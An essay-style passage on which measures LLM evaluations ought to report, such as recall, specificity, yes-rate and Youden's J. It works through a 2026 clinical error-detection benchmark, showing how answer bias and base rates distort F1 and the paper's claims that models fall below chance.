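*How to evaluate performance of prediction methods?* recommends reading six measures together. Readers can calculate all six from recall, specificity and the numbers of true and false claims, but few will do the arithmetic, and printing the yes-rate makes a bias toward yes or no obvious. A yes-rate close to the share of claims that are true doesn't show that a model can tell true claims from false ones. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Llama 3.1 8B had almost no bias toward either answer but scored close to chance on every type of question.

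A report should say how the evaluator scored unreadable answers. Ma's team counted them as no, which lowers recall, raises specificity and can make a model with formatting problems look as if it answers no to every question. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) counts them as errors whatever the correct answer, and separately reports how often they occur. Either rule works if the reader knows which one the evaluator used.

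The list could also include the reason for choosing the main metric. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for medical studies, recommends that authors justify their metrics by the clinical consequences of each type of error.

### Reading a 2026 evaluation

Zhang and Beheshti (2026) publish most of the items on this list in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They asked 15 open-weight models whether clinical notes contained a medical error, using four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each faulty note had a correct counterpart that differed by one sentence. A positive case is a note with an error, so a model with a yes-bias flags too many notes.

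The paper reports recall, specificity and the share of notes flagged, which make the problem immediately visible. Averaged over all runs, Gemma 3-4B caught 94.2% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones. On MS-Test, the largest set, its F1 was among the three highest and its paired score among the three lowest. Across 60 combinations of model and test set, F1 had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of notes flagged.

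A reader can use the class counts to work out what a model would score by always giving the same answer. MS-Test has 311 faulty notes and 286 correct ones, so flagging every note gives an F1 of 68.5%. GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti ran for comparison, had a lower F1 of 66%, although its paired score of 42.3% was far above the best open-weight model's 24.3%. GPT-5 mini's F1 and its balanced accuracy of 69% imply a recall of about 59% and a specificity of about 80%. It therefore flagged roughly 40% of the notes when 52% had errors, and this bias toward answering "no" lowered its F1.

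The published rates also qualify one of the paper's main claims, that 13 of the 15 models fall below random discrimination. Coin-flipping would get both notes right in 25% of pairs, which is higher than these models' average paired scores, but it would also get both notes wrong in another 25%. Youden's J, which is zero for random guessing, is above zero for 14 of the 15 models. Qwen 3-4B has a paired score of 17.0% and a J of 0.11, so it tells faulty notes from correct ones slightly better than chance. For several other models, J is only 0.01 to 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

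The margins printed beside the paired scores are standard deviations across two prompts and two ways of sampling the model's answers, and they don't include the error from having a limited number of notes. Based on the class counts, a specificity near 50%, averaged over the four sets, has a sampling margin of roughly 4 points. The variation between prompts can be much larger. On one English set, Llama 3.1-70B's paired score ranged from 9.0% to 45.2%. Seven models switched from a yes-bias to a no-bias on at least one set when the prompt told them to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases.

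All the faulty notes contain a substituted statement, so the results don't show how well the models would catch other kinds of error, such as something the doctor left out. The chance that a flag is correct also depends heavily on the share of notes with errors, which is unknown for a real clinic. If 5% of notes had errors and GPT-5 mini kept the same recall and specificity, only about 13% of its flags would be correct.
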